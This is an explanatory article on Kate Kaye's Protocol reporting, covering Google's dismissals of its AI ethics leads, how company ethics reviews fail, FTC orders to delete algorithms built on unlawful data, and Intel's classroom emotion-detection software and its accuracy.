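# Kate Kaye's reporting on AI ethics and accountability at Protocol

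## Kate Kaye, Protocol and company AI ethics teams after the Google dismissals

Kate Kaye is a journalist and researcher in Portland, Oregon. From October 2021 until November 2022, she covered artificial intelligence (AI) and data as a senior reporter for Protocol, a technology news site that has since closed. Her articles that people still cite are mostly about AI that companies had already built, and about who could hold those companies accountable for its effects on people. A company might do this itself by employing staff to look for harm before a product ships. Google had such a team, but it had lost both of the women who led it by the time Kaye joined Protocol.

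### From advertising data to AI

Kaye covered advertising before she covered AI. She has reported on how the technology industry uses data since around 1999, according to Tech Policy Press, and Talking Biz News lists ad targeting, privacy and government regulation among her early beats. She was managing editor and staff reporter at ClickZ, a digital marketing site, and in 2009 she published *Campaign '08*, a book on voter data and digital politics. From November 2012 she covered the data industry for Advertising Age. She then left reporting for a time to work at SalientMG, where she developed programs to raise the public profile of technology executives. She returned to reporting as an independent journalist and later joined Digiday, a trade publication, to cover Google, Facebook, the data their businesses rely on and the privacy rules that affect them.

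*Protocol taps Kaye as senior reporter* (Ahmed, 2021) announced Kaye's move to Protocol on October 29, 2021. She had already founded RedTail AI, a journalism project that explained AI concepts and tracked ethics disputes. At Protocol she covered AI and data, including the technology that businesses use to store and process their information. A reporter who has spent years covering ad targeting learns to ask where a company got its data and whether the people described in it agreed. Those questions also apply to AI, which companies build from data, and they bear directly on her later reporting on the Federal Trade Commission.

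Protocol was young and never very secure. Robert Allbritton, then the owner of Politico, launched it in early 2020 "to arm decision-makers in tech, business and public policy" with news and analysis, as an editor put it (quoted in Benton, 2020). The pandemic shutdowns followed within weeks, and the site laid off 13 people, roughly a third of its staff. The German publisher Axel Springer bought it along with Politico in 2021. Early in 2022 its president was still talking about growth and 25 new positions, according to Axios' *Protocol, the tech-focused website from Politico, to shutter* (2022). On November 15 of that year, managers told the staff of about 60 that the site would stop publishing in two days.

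Darcy (2022), in *Protocol, the tech-news focused website, will shutter*, cited people familiar with the matter who said that the site had fallen well short of its revenue goals because technology companies were buying fewer ads. Part of Protocol's income therefore came from the industry Kaye was investigating. Neither account of the closure suggests that her stories, or anyone else's, drove advertisers away, and a bad year for technology advertising explains the closure well enough.

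Kaye later became deputy director of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. In its announcement on the page *News, Press, and Media*, the group credited her with exposing the earliest forms of online political microtargeting, which aims political messages at narrow groups of voters. She has researched AI governance tools there.

### What survives of her Protocol articles

A reader who wants to go through Kaye's thirteen months of work at Protocol has to gather the articles individually. Neither Axios nor Darcy reported any plan for the site's archive. Nieman Lab's *To preserve their work — and drafts of history* (2024) observed that owners who shut a news site often do not prioritize preserving it, and cited MTV News and The Awl as recent losses.

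Other people's copies and citations fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, holds the text of Kaye's Protocol article on classroom software, *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022). An investment blog reposted material from a Protocol article of November 2, 2022 on Microsoft's research in China, under the title *Microsoft helped build AI in China. Chinese AI helped build Microsoft* (2023). The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits Kaye with calling Microsoft's Asian research lab "China's Big Tech alma mater". Monitaur's *Why AI fairness tools might actually cause more problems* (2022) has a short summary, with her name on it, of a third article, which covers software that companies use to test AI for fairness. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which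 stores old copies of web pages, is the most likely place to find the rest.

This sample is skewed because each source had its own reason to keep what it did. An incident database collects incidents. Monitaur promotes its own approach to AI governance, so an article about the flaws of simpler approaches suits it. The Dispatch was writing about the security risks of American firms working in China. The Intel story also spread because Gizmodo and other outlets wrote it up from Protocol's report. Kaye's job description included "data", so she presumably also wrote some articles about new database products, but nobody has the same motive to repost those.

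The surviving pieces are therefore not good evidence that Kaye wrote mostly exposés, or that her stories usually drew a reaction. They are more useful for studying how reporting can hold a company to account, because they include the stories that caused trouble, though there were probably many others that caused none.

### Two ways of worrying about AI

Most of what survives frames AI risk in one of two broad ways. The AI-ethics framing focuses on present harms to people, such as bias, surveillance and misuse of data, and on who is accountable for them. The catastrophic-risk framing is about very capable systems causing disaster or escaping human control.

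The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist* quotes a Facebook post by Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist at the center of the Google dispute. She wrote it after a conference in Barcelona, before she had finished her doctorate. She said she was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the A.I. community", not about machines taking over the world, because a technology that shut many people out of its making would "benefit a few while harming a great many". Her concern was who builds AI and whom it harms, which does not depend on the machines becoming especially clever. She was making a similar case years later. Stanford HAI's 2022 interview *Timnit Gebru* presents her as discussing how to break down the power structures that use AI to exploit communities.

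The other framing relies on a technical idea called the alignment problem, which Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says it's making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, defined as the difficulty of making sure that an AI system does what humans want. People who fear catastrophe imagine a system that is too capable to correct and is pursuing something nobody asked for. But Kahn's definition also covers much smaller failures, such as a chatbot that insults its user, and in those cases the two camps are often looking at the same defect. They disagree about which harms deserve attention first and whether the main danger lies in the machine or in the company that owns it.

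Both camps often talk about models and training data. A model is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts step by step as it works through examples called training data. A large language model learns from text and produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next.

The model learns whatever patterns the text contains, including the ugly ones. Tech Brew (2021), a technology newsletter, reported that when researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 to complete a sentence containing the word "Muslims", it often wrote about violence. Proponents answered that the same models could simplify legal jargon and turn plain language into computer code. Concern about bias has continued with newer models, and the British government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026) still describes language models as systems that inherit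 and amplify the biases in the human writing they learn from.

### The Google dismissals

Gebru had doubts about Google before she joined it. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), she recalled meeting Samy Bengio and Jeff Dean, two senior figures in Google's AI research, at a 2017 workshop of Black in AI, the organization she had helped to found. They suggested she work for them. She was then a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, and was attracted partly because Google was opening an office in Accra, Ghana. At Google she teamed up with Margaret Mitchell, who was building an "ethical AI" group, and the two came to lead it together. Gebru already had a reputation as an outside critic of the industry. She and Joy Buolamwini had published *Gender Shades* (2018), which measured how much less accurately commercial software classified gender for some groups of people than for others.

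The dispute that ended her time there began with a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The podcast Reimagining lists its authors as Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. *Stochastic Parrots* argues that training ever larger language models uses a great deal of energy, and that the environmental harm falls on people who are unlikely to benefit. It also argues that text scraped from the web in bulk over-represents dominant views and is too vast to document properly. The title refers to its argument that a language model strings words together according to probability, without grasping what they mean, and that readers who mistake the fluent result for understanding can come to harm. Google Search already used language models, so Google employees were criticizing their own company's technology.

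In late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, called Gebru into a last-minute video meeting and told her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) opens with Gebru in tears on her couch just after the meeting. Dean later defended the demand to staff, saying that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had not left enough time for internal review. Gebru wanted to know who had objected and why. She set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them.

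Google replied in early December that it accepted Gebru's resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said the company had fired her by email, and the two sides have disagreed ever since about whether she resigned or was fired, as Fortune (2021) reported. The undisputed facts support her account, because she had only raised the possibility of leaving later, on terms still to be settled, and Google chose the date she left.

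Sources give different reasons for Gebru's dismissal. Fortune described a conflict over the paper, while Gebru's institute, DAIR, states that Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace. The accounts are compatible, since she had also written to a group of colleagues criticizing the company's record on diversity, and Google cited that message when it cut short her employment.

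No one disputes that Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021) recounted that she had used an automated script to search through emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to document how Google treated Gebru and to raise concerns about race and gender there. Here, too, the accounts differ less on what happened than on how to interpret it. Google considered her actions a security breach, while Mitchell considered them an attempt to hold her employer to account.

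One day before dismissing Mitchell, Google announced a reorganization that moved the Ethical AI team and other staff working on fairness from Kacholia to Marian Croak. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, connected the dismissal to a longer series of employee protests at the company over military work, sexual harassment cases and the treatment of contract workers. According to Tech Brew's *Seven AI ethics experts predict 2022's opportunities and challenges for the field* (2022), corporate AI ethics became a regular headline issue with these two departures.

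In May 2021 Croak said Google would double its AI ethics research staff. A year later Hanna, a former member of the team, told Tech Brew (2022) that this "definitely hasn't happened" and that the promise had seemed more like marketing. Hanna was hardly a neutral source, having left in February 2022 for DAIR, the institute Gebru had founded. But Croak could easily have refuted the charge by giving a headcount, and in her statement she mentioned only growing teams and increasing investment.

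### How an ethics team works, and where it fails

The Google case was dramatic, so it may be a poor guide to how company AI ethics teams ordinarily fare. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, offers better evidence from interviews with technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) has published an account of the findings.

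Often a review began only when a product team asked for one. Product teams had their own deadlines, and sometimes they asked so close to the launch that there was support for only a few of the necessary fixes. Some also held back because they expected fairness to interfere with other goals, such as keeping users engaged. If the ethics workers found something serious, they could ask management to postpone the launch but could not order a delay. In the cases Ali described, the manager in charge declined.

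Ali thinks the remedy would be simple but the motive is missing. Someone senior would only have to speak up, but "all of the incentives are around launching the product immediately". The study describes two further obstacles. Companies reward what they can measure, and nobody has a good way to measure avoided harm. They also reorganize constantly, which breaks the personal contacts through which ethics workers hear about products in the first place. As a result, individuals take on the risk of objecting, and that risk is greater for people from marginalized groups. These findings make Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell look less like an exception.

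Such interviews record how ethics workers see their situation. A product manager might remember some of the refused delays as sensible decisions about trivial problems. The interviews also don't show how often a team succeeds without attracting notice. The news report *AI Ethics Teams Bulk Up in Size, Influence at Tech Firms* was more optimistic, describing teams that were playing a greater role and helping companies deal with the kind of bias that had surfaced at Twitter. Still, a team can grow and be listened to without having the power to stop anything.

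Some companies have tried to hold ethics reviews earlier. Stanford HAI describes a more formal process in which the product team completes an impact assessment, a documented study of how the system will affect people, early in the development of a new idea, so that a review no longer depends on an invitation. This process leaves open what happens if the assessment finds serious problems and the launch date is fixed, and an early assessment is of little use unless somebody can act on it.

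After the dismissals, Google also had a team called RESIN, separate from its researchers, that checked new AI products against the company's published principles. OODA Loop, summarizing a news investigation, reported that RESIN did more than 500 reviews in a year, including one of the chatbot Bard. That is about two per working day, which at least shows that product teams were submitting their work. The count does not measure how many launches RESIN delayed or changed, which would be more useful to know. Soon afterwards, its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left the role and Google split up the team. Even a busy team with a formal role in product review still depended on the company's willingness to keep it.

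### Kaye's own coverage of ethics teams and language models

Kaye joined Protocol ten months after Gebru's exit and eight months after Mitchell's, so she could not have broken either story there. Hanna's departure and the launch of Gebru's institute both happened while Kaye was at the site. Five months before Kaye arrived, Croak had promised to double Google's AI ethics research staff. The first anniversary of that promise passed during Kaye's time at Protocol, and Google had not given a headcount. In March 2022 Gebru was giving interviews about her new start, including one for the Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022).

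Very little of what Kaye may have written about company AI ethics teams after the Google dismissals has turned up. The copies and citations that carry her name are about classroom software, fairness tools and Microsoft in China. Protocol published "Tech whistleblowers like Timnit Gebru can't just move on", but the bookmark list that records the headline doesn't give an author. Another reporter may also have written Protocol's story on Twitter's ethics team.

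Language models are a similar case. In January 2022, when Kaye was three months into her job, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 retrained to follow instructions. People wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the second model would score highly. The company presented this as progress on alignment and said the model also produced less toxic output, a kind of harm Gebru and her co-authors had warned about. It was an obvious story for a reporter on AI and data. No article on it appears among the surviving pieces with Kaye's name, but given how those pieces survived, that is weak evidence that she passed it over.

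Of her remaining articles, the June 2022 piece on fairness tools comes closest to the work of an ethics team. It covers software that is supposed to test a model for bias by applying a simple numerical rule. The history above shows why such a tool would appeal to a company. It produces a number, which the ethics workers in Ali's study struggled to do, and unlike them it can't object to a launch.

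## The Federal Trade Commission's orders to delete algorithms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and some privacy law, has several times ordered companies to destroy models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers call this remedy, algorithm deletion, "algorithmic disgorgement". Kaye began reporting on it before she joined Protocol.

In July 2021, Kaye interviewed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter for Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. Slaughter wanted remedies that addressed the incentives behind illegal data collection. She argued that once a company has trained a model, the value lies in the model and the raw data hardly matters. An order to delete only the data would therefore let the company keep what it wanted the data for.

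Kaye then made a two-part podcast for Digiday, *Kill Your Algorithm*. Much of its first episode is about Flo Health, the maker of a period-tracking app. The FTC alleged that Flo had shared users' health data with Facebook and Google without permission. Flo had to change its practices and tell those companies to destroy the data. The FTC let Flo keep its prediction algorithm despite the alleged sharing, because users had agreed to let the app use their data to predict their periods.

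Protocol published Kaye's main article, "The FTC's new enforcement weapon spells death for algorithms", on March 14, 2022, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group whose lawyer she quoted. Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* preserves a passage in which she wrote that forced deletion "could become a more routine approach". The blog praised her reporting but called the headline ridiculous, a fair criticism because the orders cover only algorithms made from particular data. A follow-up article covered the practical difficulties. It survives mostly as a short description in Marketplace's *What does it mean to “destroy” an algorithm?* (2022), a radio interview she gave on March 22.

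### Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Kurbo

Kaye's article linked three cases. The oldest concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had gathered information on Facebook users through an app and, the FTC alleged, misrepresented how it would use that information. The Benton Institute noted that the firm filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint. In November 2019 the commissioners granted their staff's unopposed motion. The FTC's *Final Order* required the firm to destroy the data and any work product that came from it, "including any algorithms or equations".

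Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. According to the FTC, the company switched on face recognition automatically, with no way to turn it off, for all mobile users except those in three US states and the European Union. It also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology. Its settlement with the FTC, which became final in May 2021, required it to delete the resulting models.

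Kurbo was a weight loss app owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Children as young as eight used it to record their food, activity and weight. The FTC alleged that the signup process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13, and that hundreds of them later corrected their birthdates and kept using the app. MediaPost's *FTC Fines Weight Watchers $1.5 Milion Over Children's Privacy* reported that the company collected data from more than 18,000 children under 13 without parental permission. A court approved the settlement on March 3, 2022. WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data unless parents consented to them keeping it, and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

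There may have been no algorithms to delete. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the children's data, and that nobody had identified one.

### What a company has to delete

The FTC orders deletion after finding or alleging that a company broke the law when it collected or used the data. The cases against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum were based on false statements to users and brought under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Kurbo case was brought under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a service aimed at children to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from a child under 13. The FTC doesn't need to find a broken promise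 in a COPPA case. Ben Winters, the EPIC lawyer, told Kaye that a similar law covering everyone would let the agency act in the same way for adults.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum requires the deletion of any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users. Kurbo's order uses the same phrase for children's personal information. Ever's users could exempt their face embeddings (strings of numbers computed from a picture of a face) from deletion by consenting, but the definition of the models to be deleted makes no exception for photos from people who consented.

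The FTC gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to carry out its deletion order and gave Everalbum 90. Kurbo also had 90 days, according to the law firm Wiley's note *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). Each company then had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum also had to send the FTC a compliance report after a year.

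The words "in part" mean that the order sets no minimum share of unlawful data. Suppose a company trains a model on a million photos, and 5,000 of them came from people who never agreed. The company must delete those 5,000 photos and the whole model, just as it would if all million had been unlawful. It cannot offer to remove only the influence of the 5,000, because the order covers the model itself.

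The company keeps the other 995,000 photos and can train a new model on them. Kaye told Marketplace that nothing prevents this, and compared an algorithm to a recipe that a company can rewrite for data it obtained fairly. With only 0.5% of the photos missing, the new model would probably work about as well as the old one. If training cost $2 million the first time, the order costs the company roughly another $2 million, plus whatever it loses while it has no product. If 950,000 of the photos were unlawful, the company would have only 50,000 left and might go out of business.

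It is harder to decide whether models derived from the original must also be deleted. Suppose a second team copied the original model and trained it further on 20,000 photos that it had permission to use. The copy's starting numbers came partly from the unlawful photos, so it should be deleted too. If the team instead used the original only to label the 20,000 photos, then trained a new model on the labels, no unlawful photo went into the new model, but the labels reflect what the original learned from such photos. The Cambridge Analytica order seems to cover the new model, because it includes work product that "originated" even partly from the data, but the Everalbum order might not. Kaye's follow-up raised the similar question of whether a company would have to delete everything if a model had produced both problematic and harmless data sets.

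### Whether deletion deters more than a fine

Kaye's sources thought deleting algorithms was a stronger penalty than a fine, because companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, and as Kaye noted in her podcast, the company took in more than $70 billion that year. Facebook kept its algorithms, as did Google after a $170 million fine over children's data. The JOLT Digest recorded that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called Everalbum's treatment an "important course correction" from those cases. Alysa Hutnik, a lawyer for technology companies, told Kaye that losing a model could mean starting from scratch and would clearly affect the value of a business.

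That is evidence that lawyers took the threat seriously, but not that companies collected less data. The three cases don't provide such evidence either. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt. Everalbum had closed Ever in September 2020, and Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reported that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms. Kurbo had no known algorithm to delete. The FTC is not known to have taken a product away from a company that still depended on it in any of these cases.

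A better argument for deletion is that the FTC often couldn't impose a fine instead. When the World Privacy Forum complained that Everalbum was paying nothing, the FTC (2021) replied that Section 5 doesn't allow civil penalties for a first offense. Without deletion, the Everalbum settlement would have been even weaker. COPPA does allow penalties, but WW's came to at most about $83 per affected child.

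Deletion probably frightens a company whose main product came from data it had no right to use, but a company with plenty of clean data can retrain, and a large fine might well hurt it more.

### Tangled data, copies and proof

Pixel Envy's author wondered how anyone could extract unlawfully acquired photos from a trained model. The orders avoid that problem by requiring the company to delete the whole model, but the company still has to find every model trained on the photos. Kaye told Marketplace that companies copy data and distribute it through many processes. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told CyberScoop in 2023 that nobody designs AI systems to return to an earlier state. If a company kept poor records of which data went into which model, its managers could swear in good faith, but wrongly, that they had deleted everything.

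Other companies may hold copies. The FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica required it to name everyone with whom it had shared the data, but did not require those recipients to delete anything. In her follow-up, Kaye asked what they would have to destroy. The FTC partly answered that question in its December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had to instruct third parties that received its data to delete any models they had trained on it, though an instruction from Rite Aid is much weaker than an FTC order.

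Asked how the FTC enforces deletion, Kaye said, "We don't really know." She knew only that companies had to submit compliance reports. The Everalbum order also lets FTC staff demand records within ten days, interview employees who agree to it, and pose as customers. Kaye was still right about the main difficulty, since the FTC wouldn't tell her how it used such powers, and a company can easily keep a hidden copy of a model.

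The FTC did publish one compliance report, Everalbum's, at the World Privacy Forum's request. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision. It covered the three required deletions in one sentence, where it said that it had submitted its confirmations on time. It didn't describe which models it deleted or how. A false sworn statement would be a crime, so the sentence has some weight, but readers can't tell from it how thorough the deletion was. Paravision also reported that it was still selling face recognition. It said it had trained the technology on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and Europe, who had to obtain consent.

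Business groups worried instead that deletion would be too harsh. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce accepted that WW had agreed to its terms, but he argued that if the FTC wrote a confusing privacy or AI rule, companies acting in good faith could break it on a technicality and lose years of research. The three cases don't fit that description very well, because the FTC alleged deception in two of them and a failure to protect children in the other. His objection looks stronger against the orders' phrase "in whole or in part," which makes no allowance for a company that has 5,000 bad photos in a million and may have made an honest mistake.

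### Why the name matters

Disgorgement traditionally means giving up the profits of wrongdoing. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend thinks it is the wrong word for deleting a model, and that the mistake could matter in court. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act doesn't authorize the agency to make companies hand over past profits. If deletion were disgorgement, that ruling might bar it too. According to Margot Kaminski's review for Jotwell, Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion involves no payment and changes what a company may do from now on, which makes it a kind of injunction, and the FTC can still seek injunctions.

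The argument seems sound, but it has hardly been tested. Cambridge Analytica didn't contest its order, and Everalbum gave up the right to challenge its order when it settled.

Wilf-Townsend is critical of how the FTC has used the power, calling the practice a "no bad bytes" rule. He would first ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If the answer is very little, as he expects for large language models, he would generally oppose deletion, though he would also weigh the company's guilt, the hardship to each side and milder fixes. His test would probably spare the model in the invented example. Kaminski objects that someone would then have to put a value on the unlawful data, and avoiding that kind of calculation is one of deletion's main attractions. Her objection has merit, but without the calculation, a model that owes 0.5% of its value to unlawful data would be treated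 the same as one that owes 95%.

### Whether deletion became routine

Pam Dixon, executive director of the World Privacy Forum, told Kaye that after the Kurbo case the remedy was "definitely now to be expected" where it applied, according to The Quint's *Death to Algorithms*. Dixon wanted tougher privacy enforcement, and Kaye later went to work for her organization, but other people Kaye consulted also expected it.

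They were right for about two years. Wilf-Townsend's list of later deletion orders includes Amazon's camera company Ring and the education technology company Edmodo in 2023, then Rite Aid, and the security software firm Avast in 2024. Edmodo, like Kurbo, was a children's privacy case, so the FTC had used the remedy more than once under that law.

The Rite Aid case changed the purpose of the remedy. The law firm Mintz (2024) described it as the FTC's first use of its power over unfair practices against allegedly discriminatory AI. The agency objected to how Rite Aid had used facial recognition on people as well as to how it had gathered data. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee argues that the FTC now has two remedies under one name, and that the newer one resembles a product recall. This affects what a company may rebuild. Retraining on data collected with consent would correct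 the fault in Everalbum's models, but a system that treats people unfairly could continue to do so after the same retraining.

By 2026 the FTC appeared to be moving away from deletion. On March 30 Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people saw deletion orders as "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that a settlement released the same day with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group required neither payment nor deletion. The FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require deletion either. In the Kurbo case, by contrast, the penalty was much smaller, but the FTC also ordered the destruction of algorithms that nobody had found.

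The FTC often ordered deletion under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, and her successors seem reluctant to do so. But two settlements and a conference remark don't prove that the agency has abandoned the remedy. Meador also said that a remedy has to solve the problem, and it is hard to see what problem the algorithm clause solved at Kurbo. Deletion wasn't simply Khan's project either, because the FTC drafted the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum orders under her predecessor, Joseph Simons.

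The second episode of Kaye's podcast had anticipated something like this. It included people who remembered how Congress had sharply cut the FTC's authority in the 1980s, and who warned the agency against changing policy without consensus. No statute or rule required the FTC to order deletion. The agency had built up the practice one settlement at a time, and commissioners who disliked it could leave it out of later settlements.

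## Software that reads emotions and faces

A month after her article on the FTC, Kaye published two stories about emotion AI, software whose makers say it can infer feelings or mental states from faces, voices, words or behavior. One covered sales calls and the other online classes. The companies were still planning or testing much of what she described, so people could object before the software reached them.

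### Emotion AI on sales calls

Salespeople find it harder to judge a customer's mood on video than in person. Techdirt's *Intel Wants To Add Unproven ‘Emotion Detection’ AI To Distance Learning Tech* credits Kaye with both stories and quotes her on firms that promised to detect the "emotional state" of a deal. Uniphore and Sybill were among the firms building such products, and Zoom planned similar features.

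Uniphore's software analyzes faces, voices and gestures, and gives the seller feedback during the call. Sybill's software marks the moments in a recording when people nodded or smiled. Zoom had just released a more limited tool, Zoom IQ for Sales. TechTarget's *Privacy groups urge Zoom to abandon emotion AI research* reported that the tool worked from a transcript of the call and used data such as how many questions the customer asked. Tech Brew's *Zoom could soon add controversial emotion recognition features to its platform* explained that Zoom was still researching emotion recognition. Zoom had pointed Protocol to studies that suggested some progress in the field.

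The people selling these products made modest claims when Raconteur interviewed them. Patrick Ehlen of Uniphore said no AI system could read a person's internal emotional state with high accuracy. Sybill's chief executive, Gorish Aggarwal, said you can't tell whether someone is fearful or angry just by looking at their face. He claimed up to 95% precision for detecting nods, which is much easier to check. Neither company had yet shown that its software improved sales.

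Aggarwal also thought it would be wrong to use the software in job interviews, because candidates couldn't refuse. Kaye's second article was about students, who often can't refuse either.

### How Intel's classroom system worked

Classroom Technologies sells Class, virtual school software that runs on top of Zoom. It planned to test a system from the chipmaker Intel that was supposed to detect whether students were bored, distracted or confused. Kaye explained in Protocol how Intel built the system.

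Intel first recorded students in real classrooms, using laptops with 3D cameras. Psychologists then watched the videos and categorized the emotions they saw. The researchers trained a model using only the examples that at least two of three labelers had put in the same category. In an online class, the system would estimate a student's state from camera images of their face and information about the task they were doing. It would then signal to the teacher that somebody might need help.

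The information about the task matters because facial expressions are ambiguous. A student who frowns at the screen may be concentrating, but if the same student has just given two wrong answers and asked for a hint, confusion is a better guess.

Intel's researchers had described earlier versions in more detail. For *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States*, Okur, Alyuz and colleagues (2019) cut video from a school in Turkey into eight-second pieces and computed 188 features from each, including head movement, pose and facial expression. A separate model used 24 features from the learning software and other records, such as time spent on a question, hints used and failed attempts. Intel may have changed the system before the Class test, so the figures from these papers may not exactly match the version Kaye wrote about.

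### What the labels measure

The labels in Intel's data record what psychologists thought students were feeling, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce the psychologists' mistakes. Sinem Aslan, an Intel researcher, told Kaye that the team had looked at how much a teacher could trust the models. The team had not tested whether the models' output matched students' actual emotions.

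*Says Who?*, by Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, compared observers' labels of students' emotions with the students' own reports, using data from 124 middle school students playing a science game. Models trained on the observers' labels relied on different features of the students' behavior than models trained on the self-reports. The researchers don't conclude that either source is wrong. A student can look absorbed while feeling bored, and can also misjudge or hide a feeling when asked. Intel therefore had no perfect source of labels, which is also a reason to be careful about telling a teacher that a student "is bored".

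The requirement that two of three labelers agree is less strict than it sounds. If three people chose at random among "satisfied", "bored" and "confused" without watching the video, at least two would agree about 78% of the time, because all three labels differ in only six of the 27 equally likely combinations. Intel's psychologists did watch the video, so this number doesn't measure the quality of their labels, but it illustrates why researchers have to correct for agreement that would happen by chance.

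Intel's researchers corrected for chance agreement in their papers using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 when labelers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For *Towards Human Affect Modeling*, Aslan, Okur and colleagues had five experts label seven hours of data from five students, and got an alpha of 0.437, which they called moderate. Their counts imply that any two experts chose the same label about 62% of the time. When one expert chose "confused", the other agreed only about half the time and otherwise mostly chose "satisfied", probably partly because the definition of "satisfied" included students who seemed neutral.

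A teacher would most want to know when students are confused, and confusion may be hard to see. Angela Dancey, who teaches first-year English at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Kaye that undergraduates' faces don't usually show a lack of understanding. She asks students to write down the point they found muddiest.

The labels also depended on who assigned them. Okur, Alyuz and colleagues had five Turkish and five American experts label the same 14 hours of data from ten Turkish students. Agreement (alpha) was 0.585 among the Turkish experts and 0.472 among the Americans, but 0.379 across all ten. A company that moves such a system between countries can't assume that labels from one will work in the other.

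### How accurate the models were

The same paper reports an F1 score for each model. The score combines the share of a model's identifications that were correct with the share of real cases it found. A perfect score is 1. An identification counted as correct if it matched the label most of the experts chose.

| Activity | Experts who labeled the data | Camera model | Task-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
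| Watching lessons | American | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Watching lessons | Turkish | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Answering questions | American | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Answering questions | Turkish | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The model without a camera was clearly better when students were answering questions. It was also better at identifying confusion, scoring 0.63 and 0.66 against 0.45 and 0.57 for the camera model. Most of the objections to Intel's system concerned the camera, yet a record of answers and hints worked better for one of the system's main purposes. The camera helped more with lessons under the American labels, and a combined model might beat both.

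Intel used a related method to detect distraction. *Detecting Behavioral Engagement of Students in the Wild* (Okur, Aslan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that first checked which web pages a student was using, then analyzed the video only if the student was active on the learning platform. Checking the web pages first raised the F1 score from 0.77 to 0.82.

These numbers are hard to compare with other companies' claims. *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement in Virtual Learning* (2022), a critical review, found that researchers define and label engagement inconsistently across datasets, so two products marketed as detecting engagement could be measuring different things.

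### Whether teachers should use it

Aslan described the aim as "one-on-one tutoring at scale". A teacher with 30 students on a screen can't watch all of them. Some teachers who had tried the system in a physical classroom found it useful. One said it had revealed emotional challenges the teacher couldn't have anticipated, though Kaye got that comment from a document Intel had provided.

*Investigating the Impact of a Real-time, Multimodal Student Engagement Analytics Technology* (2019) describes a semester-long study in which one teacher used the technology with two classes. The researchers reported that the teacher gave students more help and that the students were less bored. But the study had only one teacher and no random assignment, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from ordinary differences between classes.

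The best argument for the system is that its mistakes might do very little harm, as when a teacher asks a student who is doing fine whether they need help. The roboticist Ayanna Howard made a similar point in Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*. She uses emotion software in robots that teach social behavior to children with autism, and thinks it can be useful if it is right more often than random guessing.

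Michael Chasen, the chief executive of Classroom Technologies, told Kaye that Intel's technology wasn't fully mature and that teachers shouldn't use its output alone to judge a student.

The scientific objection is that faces don't reveal emotions reliably. For a 2019 study, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues examined more than 1,000 papers on facial expression and found little hard evidence that particular expressions reliably signal particular emotions. Barrett told Scientific American that software is more accurate when it combines many people's reactions, because better-than-random results become meaningful in a large group. By that reasoning, Intel's system might be better at detecting that a lecture had become dull than at finding one confused student, though finding that student is closer to what Intel wanted it to do.

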